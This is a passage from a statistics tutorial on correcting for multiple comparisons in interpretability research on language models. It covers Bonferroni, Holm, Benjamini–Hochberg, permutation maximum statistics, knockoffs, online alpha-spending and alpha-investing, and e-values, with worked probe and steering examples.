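| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0042 ✓ | 0.0042 ✓ | 0.0042 ✓ | 0.0013 ✓ |
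| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0042 ✓ | 0.0045 ✓ | 0.0083 ✓ | 0.0027 ✓ |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.0042 ✓ | 0.0050 ✓ | 0.0125 ✓ | 0.0040 ✓ |
| 4 | 0.0053 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 ✓ | 0.0167 ✓ | 0.0054 ✓ |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 ✓ | 0.0067 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 ✓ | 0.0081 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 ✓ | 0.0094 |
| 8 | 0.041 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 | 0.0107 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.0121 |
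| 10 | 0.27 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 | 0.0134 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 | 0.0148 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0161 |
| Significant | 8 uncorrected | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

With 12 tests, the Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Each true null hypothesis has at most that chance of being rejected, and the 12 chances add up to at most 0.05. The probability of rejecting at least one true null, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore at most 0.05 however the tests are related.

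Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, then 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The fourth result passes because 0.0053 is below 0.05/9, and the fifth fails. This procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05. Suppose that m₀ of the nulls are true. At most 12 − m₀ results come before the first of them, so its threshold is at most 0.05/m₀, and the chance that any of the m₀ true nulls has a p-value that small is at most 0.05. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this doesn't require independent tests. Holm never leaves fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

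*Timesynth* (2026) describes an equivalent calculation that gives adjusted p-values. The researcher multiplies the k-th smallest of m p-values by m − k + 1, raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match that value, and caps the values at 1. The fourth result here has an adjusted p-value of 0.0053 × 9, or 0.048. Readers can apply their own threshold if the card reports this number.

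The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It starts with the largest p-value and works down, comparing the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/12, until one falls below its threshold. Here that is the seventh smallest, so that result and the six with smaller p-values are significant. If all 12 nulls were true, about 12 × 0.0292 = 0.35 results would fall below the seventh threshold by chance, and 0.35 is 5% of seven. A result can be significant even if it misses its own threshold. If the sixth p-value were 0.026 instead of 0.019, it would miss its threshold of 0.0250 but still be significant, because the seventh meets its own.

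*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the procedure for independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that it also works under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a high score on one true null never makes high scores elsewhere less likely. Scores from several models on the same sentences probably meet this condition, but differences between models don't, because if model B scores high by chance, A − B falls and B − C rises.

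The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12, which is about 3.10. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), this makes it valid under any dependence between the tests. On this list, the procedure keeps the same four results as Holm, so Holm is the better choice because it limits the chance of even one false positive.

### A few claims or a long list of leads

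Family-wise control suits a small number of claims that other people will act on. False-discovery control is better for screening, where a few false positives do little harm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends Benjamini–Hochberg as the default for reporting which of many tests are significant. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses it to decide which pairs of models have significantly similar representations.

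The series of 240 tests shows the difference. It has 24 real effects, each with power 0.8 before correction. If the tests are independent, the average numbers of right and wrong cards are roughly as follows:

| Rule | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.2 | 10.8 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.20 | 15.0 | 3.3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.10 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
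| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 3.6 | 0.05 |

A rate of 0.10 or 0.20 seems reasonable for choosing which models to study next. Either rate removes most of the wrong cards that would have been published without correction and keeps over half of the right ones.

The false discovery rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the series, so the proportion of false discoveries in a single series can be much higher. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which every null is true and all the tests have the same p-value. The false discovery rate is exactly 5%, because no result is significant in 95% of repetitions and every result is significant in the other 5%. Testing several models on the same sentences creates a milder version of this problem, because their false positives tend to occur together.

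Adding tests that are certain to be significant can also make Benjamini–Hochberg less strict. Suppose the researcher adds 12 probes for grammatical properties that every model is known to represent, all with p-values near zero. The result at 0.041 is now the 20th smallest of 24, so its threshold is 20 × 0.05/24 = 0.0417 and it becomes significant. Under Holm, only the same four of the original 12 results would be significant. Tests of known effects therefore belong in a separate family.

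### One set of shuffles for every layer and model

Bonferroni and Holm treat 32 neighbouring layers as 32 separate chances of a false positive, although the layers carry much of the same information. The maximum-statistic method, which the statisticians Westfall and Young published in 1993, allows for this overlap. Suppose a series has 12 models with 32 layers each, all tested on the same sentences, for a total of 384 AUROCs. The researcher then:

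1. shuffles the labels once, and uses that same shuffled list to refit and score the probe at every layer of every model;
2. records only the highest of the 384 scores;
3. repeats this 999 times;
4. gives each real score a corrected p-value, which is 1 plus the number of recorded maxima at least as high, divided by 1,000.

*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, which describes the method for brain imaging, explains why it works. A family contains a false positive if and only if its highest null score passes the threshold. Setting the threshold so that the highest score passes it in only 5% of shuffles therefore keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%.

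Using the same shuffle everywhere preserves the correlations between scores, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate them. In the sentiment set-up with 100 test sentences, Bonferroni over 32 layers requires an AUROC of 0.67 no matter how similar the layers are. If the layers come in groups of four that score identically, the maximum is over only eight distinct scores, and the shuffle method requires 0.64. If all 32 layers gave the same score, its threshold would fall to 0.595, as for a single test.

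The method also lets the researcher report the best layer with a valid p-value, because the best observed score is compared with maxima that were each taken over many layers too. An unbiased estimate of that layer's AUROC still requires separate data. If the same sentences have labels for two concepts, the researcher should move both labels together in each shuffle to preserve the relationship between the concepts.

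Unlike Bonferroni, the method doesn't need more shuffles as the family grows. Nineteen are enough to reach a corrected p-value of 0.05, but several hundred are better because a p-value from 19 is very imprecise.

*GLOW* (2026), which presents a method for finding regions in brain images, reports two problems with the maximum statistic. The first is that raw statistics from regions of different sizes aren't comparable, so the sizes with the most flexibility to fit the data would dominate the maximum. Probe scores have a similar problem when some models are tested on 100 sentences and others on 400, because chance produces higher scores on the smaller sets. A researcher can avoid this by converting each score to its own permutation p-value and recording the smallest p-value from each shuffle.

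The other difficulty arises when some effects in the family are real. The method then controls false positives among the remaining tests only if their null scores have the same distribution whether or not the other effects are real, a condition called subset pivotality. *GLOW* builds its regions from the data, so real effects influence which regions it tests, and the condition failed in simulations with strong effects. A fixed list of layers and models is safer, because the shuffled scores at one layer don't depend on whether another layer carries a signal.

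*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied the method to Mistral-7B. For each of 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), it measured how closely the model's arrangement of demographic groups matched the differences in their survey answers. In 5% of runs with shuffled groups, the best head reached a correlation of at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore result from searching 1,024 heads. For all six types of group, the best head had a higher correlation with the real groups than with shuffled ones, with corrected p-values of 0.0155 or less.

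In a second experiment, Robbani replaced activations from one group's prompt with those from another's and measured whether the model's answers moved towards the second group's real opinions. For groups defined by race and political ideology, layer 11 had the strongest effect. Its p-value was 0.0020 if the layer was fixed in advance and 0.066 after correcting for the choice among 32 layers. Robbani had fixed layer 11 on the basis of the first experiment, so 0.0020 is legitimate, and it remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 fixed-layer tests. A researcher who had only searched over layers would have had to report 0.066.

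The Bonferroni correction gives 0.0020 × 32 = 0.064, so the maximum statistic was no more lenient in this case. The comparability problem probably explains this, since chance may produce large values more often at other layers than at layer 11.

A researcher can also avoid the correction by fixing one test in advance. Braun's contamination study needs no correction across layers because Braun preregisters a single statistic for each model and benchmark. Braun recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for audits of several models or benchmarks.

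### Genetics' fixed threshold

Geneticists use the same significance threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, for every genome-wide study. It is a Bonferroni correction, 0.05 divided by one million. The genome has roughly ten million common variants, but people inherit neighbouring variants together, so many of the tests nearly duplicate each other. Geneticists measured the correlations between variants in people of European ancestry and estimated that testing all the common variants is equivalent to about one million independent tests.

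Because the threshold covers every common variant, readers don't need to know how many a researcher tested. Someone who publishes a single association has to meet the same standard as someone who searched the whole genome. But the threshold covers only one disease at a time, so a researcher who studies 20 diseases has 20 chances of a false positive.

Probe researchers have no agreed number of tests by which to divide the significance threshold. Geneticists have a fairly stable list of common variants, and they can measure the correlations between those variants once for everyone studying the same population. Nobody has a list of all the concepts a model might represent, and each concept can be tested with any number of sentence sets, token positions and labelling rules. The correlation between two probe tests also depends on the sentences and models used.

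A researcher can still estimate an effective number of tests for one series. In the example with layers in groups of four, the corrected threshold of 0.64 corresponds to a single-test p-value of about 0.0064. Dividing 0.05 by 0.0064 gives about eight, so the 32 layers count as about eight tests. This number applies only to that pipeline and those models.

Using the genetic threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would be arbitrary, but a probe could meet it. The probe would need an AUROC of about 0.81 with 100 test sentences, or about 0.65 with 400.

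### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

Some interpretability studies search over thousands of sparse autoencoder features instead of layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts each activation into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Testing 32,768 features against a sentiment label at the 0.05 level would produce over 1,600 false positives on average if no feature were related to the label.

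Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. A computer generates them without using the labels, but with the same correlations as the originals. Enkhbayar fitted one sentiment classifier to the originals and the copies together, then calculated for each feature

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|.

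If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier is equally likely to prefer the original or the copy, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W at or above t. The procedure selects the features above the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

is no more than the target rate, here 0.1.

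Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences. The procedure selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula gives 0.1 or less only if at most 11 features had W below −0.158.

Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% of features as noise, but the test results don't show that. The test measures whether a feature helps to predict sentiment once the classifier has the other 511, so two features that carry the same sentiment information could both fail. Enkhbayar also suggests reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the 10% limit applies to the average over repetitions, not to this set.

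The guarantee also requires the copies to have the same joint distribution as the originals, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution. Sparse features are far from normally distributed, and one of the ten highest-ranked was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. The experiment used one random seed, and its only accuracy figure, 77.4%, comes from the training data. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would be a useful check, because at a target of 0.1 it should select any features in at most one run in ten.

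### A steering audit with 84 conditions

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its output changes. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) steered models with emotion directions while the models answered a German voter-advice questionnaire. On Mistral-7B, positive emotions moved individual policy answers to the left and negative ones to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

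The abstract also reports a result with p = 0.011. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 84 would be the wrong correction here, because this result comes from a different experiment and was not picked from the 84 conditions. In that experiment, steering Mistral-7B along a direction for two styles of moral reasoning changed the model's answers to moral questions as predicted. The 84 conditions support a separate claim, that the party ranking did not change.

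The abstract doesn't mention a correction for multiple tests. A p-value of 0.011 remains significant at the 0.05 level after Bonferroni correction in a family of up to four tests. The same direction had no effect on the moral questions in Gemma-2-9B, so the family includes at least two models, which gives an adjusted p-value of 0.022. If the researchers also tried several layers, steering strengths or ways of extracting the direction, the result would probably not remain significant. An effect in one of two models is modest evidence either way, and the direction didn't transfer to either of the political tests.

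### When correction changes nothing

When the claim is only that a probe can separate two sets of texts, the effect is often too large for a correction for multiple comparisons to matter. For example, the sentiment probe's AUROC of 0.90 would still be significant after correcting for a million tests.

Published corrections often don't change which results are significant. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 18 tests in which the researchers removed or replaced parts of six models. Fourteen remained significant, some with adjusted p-values below 10⁻¹². The smallest adjusted p-value among the other four was 0.42, which implies a raw p-value of at least 0.35, so none of them was significant before the correction either. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that all 30 of its headline results survived, and calls the check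 "a weak sieve in practice". Those 30 didn't include the marginal cases, which the researchers had already reported as non-significant.

Differences between models are much less likely to survive correction than differences from chance. Suppose two models have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 on the same 100 sentences, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Each score is at least six standard deviations above chance, but the p-value for the difference between them is about 0.03. Twelve models have 66 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0008. *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design, compared eight models in 28 pairs and applied Holm's correction within each metric. On one metric 17 pairs remained significantly different, but none did on another metric that had fewer comparable cases.

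A test for a trend across models has only as many data points as there are models, however many sentences each model reads. With five models, a perfect increase with size has a two-sided permutation p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, which can pass a Bonferroni correction for at most three tests at the 0.05 level. With four models, the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, so no trend can be significant at that level. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. With that many tests, the largest correlation has to reach about 0.71 to pass a Holm correction, compared with 0.50 for a single test. None of the correlations for Recovery, one of the paper's measures, passed.

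The same limit applies to repeated runs of one model. Makou and colleagues measured how well Pythia-70M copies common and rare words, in five conditions with three draws each. Accuracy ranged from 30% for the rarer words to 67% for the most common. The test statistic was 13.5, the highest possible with five groups of three values, but the p-value after Benjamini–Hochberg correction was still 0.036.

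Trends across layers can look stronger than they are. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) correlated probe scores with layer depth for five parts of a citation, such as the title and the year. The p-values run from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.037. The largest fails Bonferroni over five tests but passes Holm, which compares the largest p-value with 0.05. The choice of correction matters less here than the sample size. The p-values match a test that treats 32 layers as independent observations, and if the layers amounted to only eight independent ones, the same correlations would give p-values from about 0.03 to 0.37.

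The location of a peak can also be uncertain even when its height is statistically significant. In Robbani's study, the best head for groups defined by race and religion passed the maximum-statistic test at p = 0.0155. But when Robbani chose the best head on 200 random halves of the groups, no head was chosen more than 22 times. For religion and political party, one head was chosen 87 times. A researcher who reports a peak layer should include a count like this, since a significant best score doesn't show that the same layer would be best on new data.

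Experiments that change activations often use few independent prompts, and their effects vary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2026) notes that steering works on average but is unreliable for many behaviours. Robbani's layer-11 effect came from 240 items, with 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of groups. Treating the items as independent gave p = 0.0005 after correcting for the choice of layer, while treating only the pairs as independent gave the 0.066 reported earlier. Another of Robbani's results, for groups defined by age and party, had an uncorrected p of 0.019 and was not significant after Holm correction over 24 tests. Adding more pairs would help much more than adding questions about the same 12.

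## Correcting a series that keeps growing

Holm's procedure and Benjamini–Hochberg both require a complete list of p-values, which a researcher never has when probing each new open-weight model as it comes out.

Suppose the researcher with 12 models publishes the four results that Holm's procedure keeps, then probes eight more models and finds nothing. With 20 tests the thresholds are stricter, and only two of the four results still pass. The third, with a p-value of 0.0038, now has to meet 0.05/18, or 0.0028. The researcher would have to withdraw two cards even though those models and their scores haven't changed. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the seven findings would fall to five, while strong new results can turn old failures into findings. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review methods that avoid this problem. An online method decides on each test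 as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow.

### Many analysts and one brain dataset

*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, by Thompson and colleagues, studies this problem in neuroimaging, where many groups analyse the same public data. Its example is two p-values from one dataset, 0.001 and 0.04. A researcher who ran both tests would apply a Bonferroni correction and report one finding, but two researchers who ran one test each at different times would both report a finding. Thompson and colleagues argue that neither the delay nor the change of researcher justifies this difference, since otherwise anyone could avoid a correction by waiting or by asking someone else to run the second test. Their rule of thumb is that tests run separately belong to one family if they would have if run together.

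They simulated 100 tests in a row on unrelated variables, 1,000 times over. Without correction, at least one false positive almost always appeared. They compared three ways of setting the threshold for each new test:

- Alpha-debt, their own proposal, divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far, so the fifth test gets 0.01. Earlier verdicts stand, and the error rate slowly rises. The thresholds for 100 tests add up to 0.26, which gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.
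- Alpha-spending divides a fixed total of 0.05 among the tests. Thompson and colleagues spent half the remainder each time, so the levels were 0.025, 0.0125 and so on.
- Alpha-investing also draws on a budget, but a significant result adds to it.

Alpha-spending and alpha-investing both kept the chance of any false positive below 5%.

Thompson and colleagues then used data from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans and behavioural measures. They tested each of 182 behavioural measures against each of 68 measurements of cortical thickness, for a total of 12,376 tests, and treated each behaviour as a separate study. The table gives the number of significant associations, averaged over 100 orderings for the last three methods.

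| Correction | Studies in random order | Likely successes earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 2 | 2 |
| Within each study only (Bonferroni) | 30 | 30 |
| Within each study only (Benjamini–Hochberg) | 44 | 44 |
| Alpha-debt | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Alpha-spending | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Alpha-investing | 0.5 | 3.5 |

They interpret the increase from 2 to 30 or 44 as false positives, provided the baseline of two is a good compromise between false positives and false negatives. This interpretation is probably too harsh. A Bonferroni correction within a study limits its chance of any false positive to 5%, so on average at most about nine of the 182 studies should have one, but 29 had a significant result. Related behaviours tend to succeed or fail together, so chance could push the count well above nine, but some of the 29 may well reflect weak, real associations.

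The order of the tests matters a great deal. In random order, alpha-spending and alpha-investing detected fewer real effects than a plain Bonferroni correction over all the tests, because little of the error budget usually remained when a real effect came up.

Someone also has to keep a record of the earlier tests. Alpha-debt needs only the number of tests, alpha-spending needs every level used, and alpha-investing needs every result in order. If researchers publish only significant results, an alpha-investing record includes the alpha gained from those results but omits the alpha used on the other tests, so the thresholds become too lenient.

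Alpha-spending also creates awkward incentives. The group that collected the data has to accept a stricter threshold for its own first analysis, and everyone has a reason to keep careless users away from the data. Robertson and colleagues expect similar resistance in shared drug trials, where a company may refuse a stricter test for its drug because other companies' drugs are in the same trial.

*Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes a database whose manager sets the significance level of every test and whose users pay for extra data to maintain its statistical power. Nobody manages public models this way. *OpenML* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic example for probe researchers, a platform that provides fixed datasets and train-test splits and stores the predictions from every run that users upload. Users still choose which runs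 to upload, so the number of stored runs can be lower than the number performed.

### Reusing weights and reusing sentences

Thompson and colleagues assume that a dataset is a fixed random sample from a larger population. A model's public weights are not such a sample if the claim concerns only that model. Chance enters mainly through the choice of sentences, since a researcher can test only a few of those the model could read. If two researchers probe the same model with independently chosen sentences, a false positive for one doesn't make a false positive more likely for the other. Earlier probes therefore don't make the weights less reliable for later tests. But the expected number of false positives still grows with the number of tests, even if each test uses new sentences.

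A reused stimulus set is much more like the brain data, because every study that uses the same 400 sentences has the same sampling error, including studies of models released years later.

When a claim covers more than one model, each set of trained weights is one observation. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of the small language model Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed. All ten were 91–99% accurate at working out which of two named people receives something. In two runs, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the last run had five. A claim about how this kind of model does the task would have a sample size of one if it relied on a single run, however many sentences the researcher tested.

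### Spending a fixed budget

The simplest online correction fixes a list of levels in advance that never add up to more than 0.05. For example, the i-th test can have the level

0.05 × 6/(π²i²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the levels add up to exactly 0.05 if the series never ends. With 50 positive and 50 negative test sentences, the results are:

| Test | Level | Total spent | Lowest significant AUROC | Chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.65 |
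|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.61 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.044 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.047 | 0.70 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.00008 | 0.049 | 0.72 | 10% |
| 240 | 0.0000005 | 0.050 | 0.78 | under 1% |

The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the tests' significance levels, however the tests are related, and published verdicts never change. Every test takes a place on the list, even if it never gets a card.

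The drawback is that later tests have low power. If the researcher can commit to stopping at 20 models, testing each at 0.0025 gives a higher level from the fourth test onward. Robertson and colleagues report that setting such a limit substantially increases the power of online methods in series of fewer than 100 tests. Using half of the remaining error allowance for each test, as Thompson and colleagues did, gives much less power in a long series. The twentieth test would have a level of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, the same as the genome-wide threshold.

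### Earning the budget back

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, allows more false positives as findings accumulate. The false discovery rate is the share of findings that are false positives, so at a rate of 5%, 20 findings can include one false positive on average. Each new finding raises the allowed number by 0.05.

In the version that Aharoni and Rosset describe, the researcher starts with a balance of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A test at level a costs a/(1 − a) if it fails and adds 0.05 if it succeeds. Suppose the researcher risks half the balance each time, and only the third test is significant:

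| Test | Balance before | Level | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.023 | no |
| 2 | 0.0238 | 0.012 | no |
| 3 | 0.0119 | 0.006 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0619 | 0.030 | |

If the third test had failed, the fourth would have had a level of 0.003.

This allows a kind of abuse that Robertson and colleagues call piggybacking. As with Benjamini–Hochberg, a researcher could include probes for known effects to get lenient thresholds for doubtful claims, so the probes for known effects need to be corrected separately.

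Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which they revised in February 2026, let a finding relax the thresholds for earlier tests too. The researcher starts from a list of alpha-spending levels and looks for the largest k such that at least k results pass when all the levels are multiplied by k. Those results are the findings. With the levels from the formula above, five tests might give:

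| Test | p-value | Alpha-spending level | Level × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.122 ✓ |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0076 ✓ | 0.030 ✓ |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0034 | 0.014 ✓ |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.0019 | 0.0076 |
| 5 | 0.0045 | 0.0012 | 0.0049 ✓ |

Alpha-spending keeps only the second result, while online Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. The first result fails on its own but becomes a finding when the second arrives, because both pass with k = 2. Later results never require a finding to be withdrawn. The final threshold for the first test is 0.122, which may surprise readers used to 0.05. A researcher can avoid findings with p-values above 0.05 by counting those p-values as 1 before applying the procedure.

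Dependence between tests can weaken the guarantees of all these methods. Alpha-investing assumes that the chance of rejecting a true null is no higher than the test's stated level, whatever the earlier results. Tests that share sentences can break this assumption. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the guarantee to tests that are positively related to others nearby in the sequence, but reusing a stimulus set for years also links tests that are far apart. Online Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate at any fixed point in the series, under the same positive dependence as the ordinary version. If the author instead stops when the results look good, the proven limit on that rate rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × (1 + ln 20), or about 0.20.

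These methods are most useful in very long series. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 tests of the effects of disabling genes in mice. Alpha-spending found 795 effects, and LORD++, a successor to alpha-investing, found 8,517. Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to all the results at once, found 12,907.

The results were very different in STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that adds new treatments over the years and compares them with a shared control group. With an allowance for up to 20 treatments, alpha-spending kept one of the first seven results (abiraterone, p = 0.001), and LORD++ kept none. Online Benjamini–Hochberg with 20 equal levels would also keep only abiraterone, because docetaxel's p-value of 0.006 is just above the threshold of 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. A series of 20 probe studies is much more like the cancer trial than the mouse data, so earned budget is unlikely to help much.

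### E-values for studies that share data

An e-value is a number, zero or higher, whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. Large values are evidence against the null. Under the null, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the average above 1.

A researcher can create an e-value by betting on a probe's guesses. Suppose each new test sentence is equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher starts with 1 unit and stakes a fifth of the current total on each guess at even odds. A correct guess multiplies the total by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. If the activations carry no information about the labels, the total stays at 1 on average, which makes it an e-value. With 60 correct guesses out of 100, the total reaches about 7.5, and with 65 it reaches about 57.

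A second researcher can continue betting from the 7.5 on new sentences, even if they only started because the first result looked promising. The combined e-value is the product of the two studies' e-values. This product is valid if the studies are independent, or if the second e-value still averages at most 1 under the null given the first result. The product is not valid if both researchers use the same sentences. Suppose that under the null they always get the same e-value, 20 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. The product is then 400 one time in twenty, so it averages 20 instead of 1.

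The average of the e-values is always valid, because if several quantities each have an expected value of at most 1, so does their average, however they are related. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that when the dependence between the e-values is unknown, essentially no other method that treats all the studies alike can do better.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) proposes the e-BH procedure for testing several different claims. The researcher sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at least K/(kα), and reports the top k as findings. With 12 models and α = 0.05, the procedure yields findings if one e-value is at least 240, two are at least 120, or four are at least 60.

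The proof is short. Each false finding among k findings adds 1/k to the false share. To count as a finding, it must have an e-value e of at least K/(kα), so 1/k ≤ αe/K. Since e averages at most 1 under the null, each true null adds at most α/K on average, and even if all K nulls are true, the total averages at most α. The proof holds however the studies are related.

This protection greatly reduces power if the researcher only has p-values. Wang and Ramdas give a conversion, 1/√p − 1, which turns p = 0.0004 into an e-value of 49. Holm kept four of the 12 results, but e-BH keeps none when their p-values are converted this way. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also describes e-BH as conservative in practice. e-BH works better with e-values that researchers build directly from the data, as in the betting example.

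E-values suit authors who don't coordinate because readers can combine the results without knowing which sentences their studies have in common. A reader can even pick any S of the K results and keep the false discovery rate at or below α, as long as each chosen e-value is larger than K/(Sα) (*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, 2022), but the same isn't true of p-values.

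But readers still need to know how many studies there were. If one of five attempts at the same claim gave an e-value of 100 and the other four are missing, a reader can safely count those four as zero, which gives an average of 20. If there were 50 attempts, the average could be as low as 2. The online version from Fischer and colleagues works under any dependence and stays valid if the author stops when the results look good, but it also needs an agreed list of levels. If two authors both use the first level on the list, they use the same part of the error budget twice.

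### E-values in claims about circuits

He et al. used e-values to test claims of the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry the answer". They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from another prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Such a claim is true if even one set of heads works, so they averaged the evidence over the candidate sets. Multiplying the evidence was also valid because they collected the data in sequence, but it required 5 to 143 times as many trials in language models.

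When a search suggested the candidates, the j-th one got a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)), so the first got 1/2 and the second 1/6. The weights never add up to more than 1, as in alpha-spending. Each candidate was judged only on evidence collected after the search had proposed it.

In one study, researchers registered 224 claims about seven language models before running the final trials. They tested 223, and 220 had e-values of at least 20. Applying e-BH to all 224 therefore limited the false discovery rate to 224/(220 × 20), or about 0.051. The claims overlapped heavily, with several thresholds for the same model and task, so e-BH, which allows any dependence among them, was the right choice.

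He and colleagues chose their claims after about eight million exploratory trials and registered only those that a pilot had suggested were true, so their high success rate doesn't mean that most claims about circuits are true. They could also count their claims exactly because one team ran everything.

### Why machine learning benchmarks held up

Machine learning researchers have reused popular test sets for years with little correction. Such reuse is risky in theory, and it inflated the results of an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

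The damage to real benchmarks was smaller than many had feared. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises studies that built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones. The ranking of the models barely changed. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study that also found little overfitting in a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site that keeps some test data hidden from competitors.

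Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of choosing settings on the test set by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings and chose the best on either separate validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with fewer than 3,000 examples. When they chose settings the same way for all models, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and two adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two. When they tuned one model on the test set and its competitors on validation data, 18 of 40 models gained at least one place.

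This is reassuring for comparing models that all went through the same selection, but much less so for a probe card, where the claim is usually that a score is above chance. Raising every score by 0.05 doesn't change the ranking, but it can make null results look like findings.

Probe test sets are also far smaller. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items. The best of 30 independent null probes would average an AUROC of about 0.51 with 10,000 test sentences and about 0.62 with 100. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting a test set is harder with many classes, and most probes have only two. A probe researcher can also rewrite the sentences after seeing a result, whereas Kaggle competitors can't change the test data.

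Probe researchers can often get new data easily, and Thompson and colleagues recommend using independent samples to protect against false positives. The researcher in the 240-test example could retest only the 30 significant results on 100 new sentences, again with power 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05. On average, about 15.4 real effects and 0.5 false ones would remain. Benjamini–Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 0.20 keeps about as many real effects but 3.3 false ones.

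The retest also suits a growing series, because when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of passing both tests is 1 in 400 however many models are added later. This holds only if the researcher uses the new sentences once per claim and accepts the result, and if the new sentences don't repeat a flaw in the old ones.

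## Registering a series before running it

A researcher preregisters a series by publishing a dated, unalterable statement of the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the relevant results. Readers can later compare this plan with what the researcher did. This makes it easier to check that the researcher accepted the result of a retest on new sentences, as a fair retest requires, and didn't choose the family of tests to suit the p-values, which would make the multiple-comparisons correction invalid. Readers can't check either from a finished card.

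### What to fix for the series and for each study

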